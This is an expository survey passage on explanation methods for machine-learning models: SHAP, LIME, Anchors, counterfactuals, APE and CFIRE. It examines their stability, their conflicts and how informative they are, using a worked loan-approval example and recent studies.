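An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as an income between 34,000 and 38,000 and debts between 2,000 and 5,000, instead of a single altered case. Like a rule, it covers many cases, but these would have had a different outcome.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated house prices with help from a random forest. One group had no explanations. The others had SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the model's predicted price by €50,000. The experiment did not include rules, and the model predicted a number instead of a class.

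For the first 20 houses, participants saw ten features, the model's price and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. The table shows how much each explanation reduced their error compared with no explanation.

| Explanation | Reduction in error (standard deviations) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Single counterfactuals | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Interval counterfactuals | 0.16 | below 0.05 |

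In the study by Röber and colleagues, the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Only interval counterfactuals did significantly better than no explanation, and the improvement was small. These data do not support the researchers' conclusion that interval counterfactuals are superior to the other two types.

They also treat a smaller error as a sign that people understood the model better. This is doubtful, because the model's predicted price was on the screen and was fairly accurate, so people could improve their estimates just by staying closer to it. For the next 20 houses, participants had to estimate the model's prediction before seeing it, which tests understanding more directly. None of the explanations made a significant difference on that task.

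For the last 30 houses, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations (*p* < 0.01), while scores and single counterfactuals had no significant effect. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model was usually sensible. Interval counterfactuals had this effect only when participants could see all ten features of a house. When the researchers hid three features, every group chose the model more than half the time, and it no longer mattered which explanations they had seen.

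## How far either explanation can be relied on

Anchors, LIME and SHAP all describe a model's outputs for altered versions of a case, so their explanations depend on which versions they use. Sarpong and Commey point out that Anchors and LIME draw these versions from closely related distributions, although Anchors returns a rule and LIME returns a list of scores.

### A different population of applicants

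The loan classifier approves anyone who has both a steady income and a clean record, or who has a guarantor. It approves applicant B, who has the income and the record but no guarantor. Suppose 92% of applicants have a steady income and 92% have a clean record, rather than half in each case. Half still have a guarantor, and the three features are still independent.

| | Half have each feature | 92% have the income, 92% the record |
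|---|---|---|
| Precision of "steady income, therefore approve" | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Anchor for B | steady income and clean record | steady income |
| Base value for SHAP | 0.625 | 0.923 |
| B's score for income | +0.292 | +0.058 |
| B's score for record | +0.292 | +0.058 |
| B's score for no guarantor | −0.208 | −0.039 |

The model and B are unchanged, but "steady income" now passes the usual threshold of 0.95 on its own. ("Clean record" does equally well, so chance decides which of the two B gets.) The rule is wrong for applicants who have only a steady income, because the model refuses them. They are 4% of applicants with a steady income but 48% of everyone the model refuses. A rule with 96% precision can therefore be wrong about nearly half of the refusals.

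Raising the threshold to 0.97 would help here, because the search would then reject "steady income" and return the two-condition rule, which covers 85% of applicants instead of 92%. State and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments with Anchors, where a higher threshold made the rules longer and reduced their coverage. But no threshold below 1 is safe for every population. If 99% of applicants had a clean record, "steady income" would have a precision of 0.995 and would pass the 0.97 threshold too.

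SHAP ranks the features in the same order, but the scores are about a fifth of their former size. They add up to the difference between B's prediction and the average, which is smaller now that the average applicant has a 92.3% chance of approval. A reader who sees income's score of +0.058 could easily conclude that income hardly mattered, although B would lose the loan without it.

Neither column of the table is uniquely correct, just as no choice of reference applicant is. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the reference population as part of what SHAP computes, and an anchor's precision depends on that population too. A published rule can therefore go out of date. If the share of applicants with a clean record fell back to half, the precision of "steady income, therefore approve" would drop to 75% without any change to the model. Only rules proved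 from the model's own logic are unaffected by such shifts.

Developers can also deliberately build models that yield misleading explanations, as earlier work reviewed by Günther and colleagues has shown.

### Explaining the same case twice

Even with a fixed population, a method that samples from it can give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang and colleagues show this with a neural network that rates a credit applicant as a bad risk with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the status of the checking account and credit history.

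To measure how common this is, Hwang and colleagues explained each case five times, each time using a fresh sample of 100 past cases to fill in the unknown features. For one type of neural network, the feature that ranked highest on average came first in about 96–97% of runs on two small datasets, one about German credit and the other about diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset, it came first in only 70% of runs, and two runs on the same applicant had different top features 42.9% of the time. Choosing the 100 cases more carefully reduced that disagreement to 32%.

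The scores moved little between runs, but many were so close together that small shifts changed their order. Applicant B is an extreme case, since income and record have exactly equal scores when half of all applicants have a steady income and half have a clean record. If a sample contained more people with a steady income than with a clean record, the record would usually come first, because a rarer feature moves the average output more when it is revealed. A lender who reported only "the main reason" would then be naming the record because of which applicants were sampled. It would be better to report both features, or to compute the scores several times and show how much they vary, as Hwang and colleagues recommend.

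On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones, so high confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation.

Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data can remove most of the variation, but it may produce the same distortion every time. Hwang and colleagues tried a summary made of cluster centres and compared it with SHAP scores based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed substantially from those of the full data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. A larger sample is a sounder remedy but takes longer to compute, and explaining 9,000 cases once already took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. For tree models, a lender can avoid the problem by using TreeSHAP's exact algorithm with a fixed reference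 population.

The comparison by Guidotti and colleagues showed that Anchors' explanations also change between runs. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, tested how stable each method is when the data changes. They replaced some values in the training data with values from similar cases, gave each method both versions of the data, and compared the resulting feature rankings. On all five datasets, SHAP was the most stable method and Anchors the least stable.

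The test used only five or ten cases per dataset, and its scoring exaggerates disagreement between rules. Chatterjee and colleagues had to turn each rule into scores, so they scored each feature by the share of cases its condition excludes, or zero if the rule does not mention it. Applicant A has all three features and therefore two correct rules. "Guarantor" becomes the scores 0, 0 and 0.5, and "steady income and clean record" becomes 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The rank correlation between them is −1, the lowest possible, although both rules are correct. Some of the instability of Anchors therefore comes from choosing among correct rules, but it is still a problem for an applicant who asks twice and gets two unrelated reasons.

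Variation between similar cases is harder to interpret than variation between runs. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that if a slight change to the case transforms the explanation, the model may be at fault rather than the explanation method. A and B differ only in the guarantor, yet with equally common features their anchors share no condition, which accurately reflects how the classifier treats them. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP with both the model and the case fixed, so they could rule out the model's response to a changed case as the cause of the variation.

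### Score methods that disagree

Larger samples would not make different scoring methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted methods as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs were different. They rarely cared about the exact scores, since LIME's and SHAP's are on different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

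Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use a neural network's gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature). They took enough samples for the results to settle, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain differences between the methods. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. On photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between their scores for patches of the image.

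Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, two methods based on the plain gradient agreed strongly with each other, as did two methods that also use the feature's value, but methods from different groups disagreed. For the earlier applicant with a short stay at the same address, the gradient is +2 points per year and the SHAP value is −10, and both numbers are correct despite their opposite signs.

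The loan classifier can produce a similar conflict within LIME. For applicant B, a surrogate that weights all eight kinds of applicant equally ranks the guarantor first, with a weight of 0.75. The surrogate that fits B closely ranks it last, with a weight of 0.19. A data scientist who ran both would get opposite rankings, even though neither run contained an error.

More worryingly, practitioners have no good way to deal with such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve disagreements, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. It would be better to decide first whether one wants to know the effect of a small change or the difference from an average applicant, and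 then discard the methods that measure something else.

### Anchors with opposite predictions

Two anchors can contradict each other. In the population where 92% have a steady income and 92% a clean record, B's anchor is "steady income, therefore approve". For a refused applicant who has only a steady income, the search returns "no clean record and no guarantor, therefore refuse". This applicant meets the conditions of both rules. Both are valid anchors, with precisions of 0.96 and 1 respectively.

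When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors, they thought this possibility was unlikely because every anchor has high precision by construction. But *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* repeated the experimental setup Ribeiro and colleagues had used and found overlaps in every setting. The table gives the share of pairs with opposite predictions that overlapped, for each model and dataset.

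| Model | Income | Recidivism | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.86% | 7.81% | 9.38% |
| Boosted trees | 4.03% | 0.31% | 2.47% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Random forest | 3.27% | 0.25% | 1.18% |

For the neural network on the income data, this amounts to 3,212 conflicting pairs among 597 anchors.

The study suggests that more accurate models have fewer conflicts, but the lending data don't fit this pattern. There, the neural network was the least accurate model and had the fewest conflicts, while logistic regression was almost as accurate as the best model and had the most. Coverage may be part of the reason, because rules that cover more cases are more likely to overlap. In Ribeiro and colleagues' own tests, anchors for logistic regression had the highest coverage on all three datasets.

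These figures count pairs of rules, not people. Anyone who satisfies two contradictory rules must be an exception to at least one of them, so for rules *R*₁ and *R*₂ with opposite classes,

P( *z* satisfies both ) ≤ (1 − precision(*R*₁)) · coverage(*R*₁) + (1 − precision(*R*₂)) · coverage(*R*₂)

In the loan example, the right side is 0.04 × 0.92 + 0 = 0.037, which matches the 3.7% of applicants who satisfy both rules. If two anchors each have 95% precision and cover 10% of cases, at most 1% of cases can fall under both. The study also counted an overlap whenever the two sets of conditions were logically compatible, without checking whether any real person met both.

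Ribeiro and colleagues were therefore right that any one pair of anchors will rarely conflict over a real case. But an auditor with hundreds of anchors has thousands of conflicting pairs, and even a small chance of each pair conflicting over a real case could add up. The study did not measure how many people were affected, but it does establish that nobody can treat a collection of anchors as a consistent description of a model.

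### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, who first posted their framework in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026, argue that explanations have a limit that better sampling and clearer reporting would not remove. They assume that someone has computed the explanation perfectly and honestly, and ask whether we can then learn anything from it about the model's behaviour on other cases.

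Let *F* be the set of models that the reader thinks possible, such as all decision trees. Once the reader has seen the prediction for a case *x*, only the models that give that prediction remain, and we can call this set *F*(prediction). The explanation narrows it further to *F*(explanation), the models for which the same explanation of *x* would also be correct. Now draw a random sample *S* of other cases. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

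P( the models in *F*(explanation) can label *S* in fewer ways than those in *F*(prediction) ) > 0

This is a weak requirement, because ruling out one way of labelling the sample is enough to meet it. It is still stricter than having to rule out one model, because two models can differ only on inputs that no sample is likely to include.

The loan classifier's explanations pass easily. Suppose a reader knows that there are three independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, and that the model approves applicant B. The other seven kinds of applicant could each be approved or rejected, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible classifiers.

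| What the reader learns about B's approval | Classifiers still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 128 |
| "Steady income and clean record", precision 1 | 64 |
| "Steady income", precision 0.75 | 48 |
| The exact SHAP scores | 1 |

A reader can infer from the rule with precision 1 that the model also approves A, which halves the number of possible classifiers. The reader can work out the whole classifier from the SHAP scores. The guarantor's score alone is enough, because −0.208 is the lowest it can be for any classifier that approves B, and only this classifier has that score.

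With so few kinds of applicant, every constraint affects cases that a sample will contain. This changes when features are continuous, such as an exact income, and the model may be a decision tree of any depth. A deep tree can give a special output to a tiny region around any single applicant. Günther and colleagues prove the following results for continuous features:

| Explanation | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
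|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision exactly 1 | informative | informative |

An anchor that allows exceptions rules out no labelling of a finite sample. To prove this for an anchor with precision 0.95, we can build a tree that has the same anchor and gives the sample any labels we choose. We draw a tiny box around each sampled case that satisfies the rule but should get the other class, and the tree gives that class inside the box. We make the boxes small enough that together they use less than the permitted 5% of exceptions, then add exceptions elsewhere until the precision is exactly 0.95. If the precision is exactly 1, no exceptions are available, so every sampled case that satisfies the rule must get the stated class.

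The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that only some cases affect the scores. To score *x*, SHAP keeps some of *x*'s feature values and replaces the rest, so apart from the model's overall average output, it uses only cases that share at least one exact value with *x*. When features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such case. A deep tree can therefore have any outputs on the sampled cases without changing the scores, provided that its outputs on the cases SHAP uses stay the same and its outputs in some other region restore the average.

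Neither construction works when the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ regions, and some samples need all of them, leaving none to correct the average or the precision. The explanation therefore rules out at least one way of labelling such a sample.

The negative results hold even with any finite number of SHAP explanations, or of anchors with exceptions that do not overlap. SHAP also remains uninformative if the reader knows that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, as long as those functions can be arbitrarily complex. This is surprising, because for such models a SHAP value is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average.

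SHAP scores can be uninformative even for a simple model if its features are closely related. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal in real data, and the model's output has a known average and is constant within each cell of a known grid. SHAP combines feature values from different people, so its scores depend on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur. Those outputs could be anything without changing the model's output for any real case.

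### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns the worst case, not typical trained models. A tree could put a tiny box around each of a thousand chosen applicants, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a tree. The anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues tested on new records stayed close to their target precision.

The order of the steps in the proof also matters, because Günther and colleagues draw the sample first and then construct a tree to fit it, whereas a lender's model exists before the next applicant arrives. If an anchor has a precision of 95%, a random new applicant who satisfies it has a 95% chance of getting the stated class, however deep the tree. For a fixed model, the odds against ten such applicants all being exceptions are about ten trillion to one. "Uninformative" here means that the reader can exclude nothing with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave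 it to future research to extend the framework to readers who accept high probability instead.

This reply works better for anchors than for SHAP. Subtracting B's scores from the output gives the base value, 0.625, which correctly predicts that the model approves 62.5% of all applicants. But the scores do not give an approval rate for applicants who resemble B, while an anchor gives one for applicants who meet its conditions.

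The positive results are modest too. A sum of 400 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 1,200, and because that depth is limited, its explanations are informative under the theorem. But a tree of that depth could have far more regions than there are people to put in them, so an applicant would learn almost nothing from the limit. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help a developer explore data or find bugs, where a wrong guess does little harm. For high-risk decisions, they want the explanation to come with further facts about the model, such as how quickly its output can change near the case being explained.

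## Matching the explanation to the question and the case

Rules and scores do badly on different cases, and they suit different questions. This suggests choosing between them case by case.

### A rule with nine conditions

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that Anchors does badly on some cases. In their example, a model gives a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. According to his anchor, the model predicts "over $50,000" for anyone who is male, white, married, a husband, aged 29 to 37, a high-school graduate, in a blue-collar job, living in the United States and with low capital losses. The rule is precise, but it fixes nine of the 12 features in the data, so it applies to few other people.

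The rule is so long because almost any change to the man's attributes changes the prediction. A reader learns little except that the man is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME's scores may be preferable here because they could at least give some insight into the model, although people may still apply them to the wrong cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same problem with rare classes. Suppose a lender's model refuses 2% of applicants. For an approved applicant, a rule with no conditions already has a precision of 98%, so it passes the usual threshold of 95% but explains nothing. For a refused applicant, the same empty rule has a precision of only 2%, and the search has to add conditions until precision reaches 95%. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the models behind their example rules on balanced data, which avoids this problem.

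The length of a rule depends on how many features could change the class, which cannot be determined from the probability alone. A prediction with a probability near 50% can still have a short rule. If a model gives 57% to everyone with a guarantor and 10% to everyone else, the single condition "guarantor" is enough.

### Examining the boundary first

*When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (2022) introduced Adapted Post-hoc Explanations (APE), a method that examines the classifier's decision boundary near a case and then picks the explanation format. Delaunay describes the method in full and shows why it is needed, using a test problem with two features. The boundary curves around the explained case, and the nearest cases of the other class fall into three groups. A weighted sum fitted near one group gives the first feature a weight of 0.79, and one fitted near another gives it −0.53,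 so someone who saw only one set of weights would be misled.

APE works as follows:

1. Find a close counterfactual. APE draws 2,000 altered copies near the case and shrinks the search area until every copy has the same class as the case. It then widens the area until some copies get another class, and takes the closest of these.
2. Draw new cases around that counterfactual, far enough out to reach the original case. The sample then has cases on both sides of the boundary.
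3. Test whether the cases on each side form a single cluster.
4. Test whether a flat boundary could separate the two clusters. As a shortcut, APE checks that every case's nearest neighbour has the same class as the case itself.
5. If both tests succeed, fit a weighted sum around the counterfactual and widen its region for as long as the fit does not get worse. Otherwise, return a rule from Anchors or a small decision tree.

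The user also gets the counterfactual, or several if the boundary is complicated. Delaunay illustrates both outcomes with a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. For a 42-year-old woman in first class with three children, APE chose feature-importance scores: 0.5 for sex, 0.2 for class and 0.2 for children. The counterfactual was the same passenger as a man. For a 25-year-old man in second class, it chose the rule "male and no children, therefore died". The three counterfactuals made him a woman, gave him two children, or made him a woman with one child. The third adds little, because changing his sex was already enough to change the prediction.

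To test whether APE selects the right kind of explanation, Delaunay set half of the features in several datasets to zero, so that the models could not use them. The weighted sum's ranking of the features almost perfectly matched the model's own where APE selected a weighted sum, and was much less reliable where it did not. This is good evidence that APE can detect when scores can be trusted, at least on tabular data. On text, Delaunay deleted the words that the scores ranked highest and measured how much confidence the model lost. For one language model on news articles, the loss was 0.56 where APE selected scores and 0.21 where it did not. But in ten of the twelve comparisons on text the difference was under 0.05, and in one of those ten the loss was larger where APE did not select scores.

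The share of cases that failed the test was almost 100% for a dataset of blood donors and at most 16% for the Titanic dataset. On the census income data, it was 25% for one model and 65% for another, so the right format depends on the model as well as the data.

Delaunay also reports that choosing the format for each case improved accuracy by 0.21 on average compared with always using LIME or a similar method. This figure is doubtful because some of the reported accuracies for weighted sums on two-class problems are as low as 0.22, far worse than guessing. These values may instead measure how much of the variation in the model's probabilities the sum explains. If so, the comparison with rules mixes two scales.

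APE's advice can also conflict with that of Ribeiro and colleagues. They recommend scores when a case is close to the boundary, while APE recommends them when the boundary is simple. The man with the nine-condition anchor could be close to a complicated stretch of boundary, where neither format works well.

The loan classifier, which approves anyone with (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor, has a simple boundary. A points system that gives one point for the income, one for the record and two for the guarantor, and approves anyone with at least two points, classifies all eight kinds of applicant correctly. No such system exists for a lender who approves anyone with exactly one or all three of the features. By APE's logic, that lender should explain its decisions with rules, but the rule for applicant A, who has all three features, would list all three and cover only applicants identical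 to A. A case that is bad for scores can therefore be bad for rules too. Delaunay acknowledges that APE tests only whether a weighted sum is suitable and cannot predict how good the rule will be.

### Turning scores into rules

One can also combine the two by computing scores and converting them into rules. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) does this for a whole class at a time. It takes the cases the model assigned to that class and computes feature scores for each, using LIME, SHAP or a third method for neural networks. For each case, it keeps every feature that accounts for more than 1% of the total score, ignoring signs. It then finds sets of features that often occur together and, for each set, draws the smallest box around the cases that share it. If the box also contains cases of other classes, a small decision tree divides it up. Finally, CFIRE selects as few boxes as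 it can to cover the class and presents them as rules joined by "or".

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. When both methods used the same number of rules, CFIRE scored higher than Anchors on 13 datasets on a measure combining precision and coverage. With no limit on rules, Anchors scored higher on eight datasets but used more than twice as many rules on average. CFIRE failed to produce usable rules for every class on only 13 of the networks, while Anchors failed on 564 with the same number of rules and on 65 with no limit.

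Converting scores to rules loses their signs and sizes, as the loan classifier shows. If we apply CFIRE to SHAP scores for all the approved applicants, every feature passes the 1% threshold, so the decision tree alone determines the rules. It produces the same two rules as LORE's tree: "guarantor", and "no guarantor, steady income and clean record". Together they describe the classifier perfectly, which is better than the single anchor for A. But the second rule, which covers applicant B, lists the missing guarantor as a condition for approval, although its SHAP value was −0.208. A reader could easily conclude that lacking a guarantor helped B. The sizes are lost because a feature with 2% of the total score counts as much as one with 60%.

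When scoring methods disagree, the rules based on their scores also differ. For one network that predicts who will give blood, the rule for donors based on LIME used how recently people had donated and how much they had given in total, while the rule based on the third method used only the total amount. The two sets of rules were almost equally accurate.

Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, convert the scores of one case at a time. Their data are time series, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat, and each moment is a feature. PHAR keeps the moments with the largest scores, varies their values together at random, and finds a range for each within which the predicted class stays the same. For one heartbeat, it gave these rules:

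| Source of the rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| SHAP scores | 14 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| LIME scores | 36 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The perfect precision is less impressive because a quarter of the dataset's 200 heartbeats were for testing, so a coverage of 0.02 means one heartbeat, presumably the one being explained. Mozolewski and colleagues rightly argue that the longer rules show which stretches of the heartbeat mattered, while the two thresholds from Anchors only pick out isolated moments. Plotting the original scores along the heartbeat would also show which stretches mattered.

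Across all 43 benchmark datasets, the converted rules were roughly as good as those from Anchors, which were slightly better and had the fewest conditions. All three methods were too slow to run on more than a third of the datasets. Mozolewski and colleagues did not test whether experts find the converted rules clearer.

A gentler way to combine the two formats is to let scores guide the search for a rule. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024), the search starts with only the highest-scoring feature available, then the top two, and so on. On 30 datasets, Kozielski and colleagues measured the overlap between the features in each rule and the most important features of a random forest, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap averaged 0.69 when SHAP scores for the individual case guided the search and 0.18 without scores.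 The guided rules agreed with the forest's predictions slightly less often.

The rise to 0.69 is unsurprising, because the rules were judged against the kind of ranking that had guided them. The 0.18 is more interesting, because rules found without guidance still agreed well with the forest's predictions on new cases (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Rules can therefore predict a model's output well even when most of the features in them are not the ones the model relies on most.

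### What the person wants to know

"Why did I get this result?" can mean at least two things. Someone who wants to know how they differ from other applicants needs scores and the reference they are measured against. Someone who wants to know which facts were enough to decide the result needs a rule, or all the rules if several apply, as they do for A. If the result is a number, such as an interest rate, scores are the natural choice because they account for all of it. The experiments on understanding support fitting the format to the question, since people did best with whichever format contained the answer.

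A rule is clearly better than scores for telling whether a similar case would be treated the same way. B's colleague can expect an approval if they have a steady income and a clean record. An ordinary anchor is enough for a rough expectation, but a lender who wants to promise equal treatment needs a rule with no exceptions. Only people very much like the man with the nine-condition anchor can expect the same prediction he got. Neither format helps much in his case, though a list of scores could hide the problem.

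A person who wants to know what would change a decision needs a counterfactual. For example, the loan classifier refuses both an applicant with only a steady income and an applicant with none of the three features. As before, the scores are calculated assuming that half of all applicants have each feature.

| | Only a steady income | None of the three |
|---|---|---|
| A correct rule | no clean record and no guarantor, therefore refuse | no clean record and no guarantor, therefore refuse |
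| SHAP: income | +0.083 | −0.083 |
| SHAP: record | −0.292 | −0.083 |
| SHAP: guarantor | −0.417 | −0.458 |
| What would lead to approval | a clean record or a guarantor | a guarantor, or both an income and a clean record |

Only the last row answers the question. The same rule is correct for both applicants, but a clean record would get the loan for only one of them. The scores also don't show whether a clean record would be enough. In the first column, the guarantor has a larger negative score than the record, although fixing either would get the loan. In the second, the record has a negative score, but fixing it alone would not get the loan.

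Counterfactuals can describe impossible or useless changes. For example, one might show that a man on the Titanic would have been predicted to survive if he were a woman, which is not a change he could have made. The search method in APE reduces part of this problem by accounting for how much each feature varies in the data. Delaunay found that this method's counterfactuals were closer to real cases than those of the older method it extends. But a realistic change can still be out of reach for a particular person, so someone has to specify which features that person can change.

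The advice about sex, though useless to the applicant, is what an auditor wants to see. The most direct way to check whether a model uses a feature it should not is to change only that feature and query the model again. If the class changes, the feature affected the decision. The model may still use the feature even if the class stays the same, just as A keeps the loan without the guarantor, so the auditor should also look at the probability, if there is one, and repeat the test on many people.

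A rule can also provide this kind of evidence. The nine-condition anchor includes "white" and "male", which suggests that the model uses race and sex, as with the recidivism model. But a model may also use features that the rule omits, and A's anchor omits two of them. Scores are better for a first search because they cover every feature. If SHAP fills in unknown features by drawing values from everyone, a feature that the model ignores gets exactly zero, so an exact score other than zero proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, though perhaps not decisively in this case. If a postcode stands in for race, all of these methods will show only that the model uses the postcode.

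### Who is asking

Delaunay argues that no single technique suits every user. A developer may want to debug the model, while a customer wants a reason to trust it. In a hospital, a model's supplier and the doctors who use it have different concerns. Delaunay also cites research in which people rejected explanations that seemed too simple for problems they considered complex. A doctor might therefore reject a correct anchor because it has only one condition.

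It seems better to ask what the person wants to know and show one format, with the others available on request, than to show them all at once. Delaunay sees promise in combining formats, but Hase and Bansal found almost no improvement on the income data when they showed people four explanations at once. A developer looking for faults could start with scores over many cases and then use rules to examine the suspicious ones. A refused customer mainly needs a counterfactual with achievable changes.

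Legal duties to explain do not prescribe either format. In the United States, a lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Listing the features with the most negative scores, without the numbers, would fit this duty if the lender chose a sensible reference. For the refused applicant with only a steady income, both the scores and the rule point to the record and the missing guarantor. The lender would not have to add that fixing either one would be enough. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice suggested using a counterfactual in the Austrian phone contract case (C-203/22), but a counterfactual alone might not meet the court's requirement to show which data the decision used. For example, "with a guarantor, you would have been approved" does not mention the applicant's record,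 which the model also used. A European lender would therefore be safer giving both a counterfactual and a plain account of all the data that affected the decision. Scores are a better starting point for that account than a rule.
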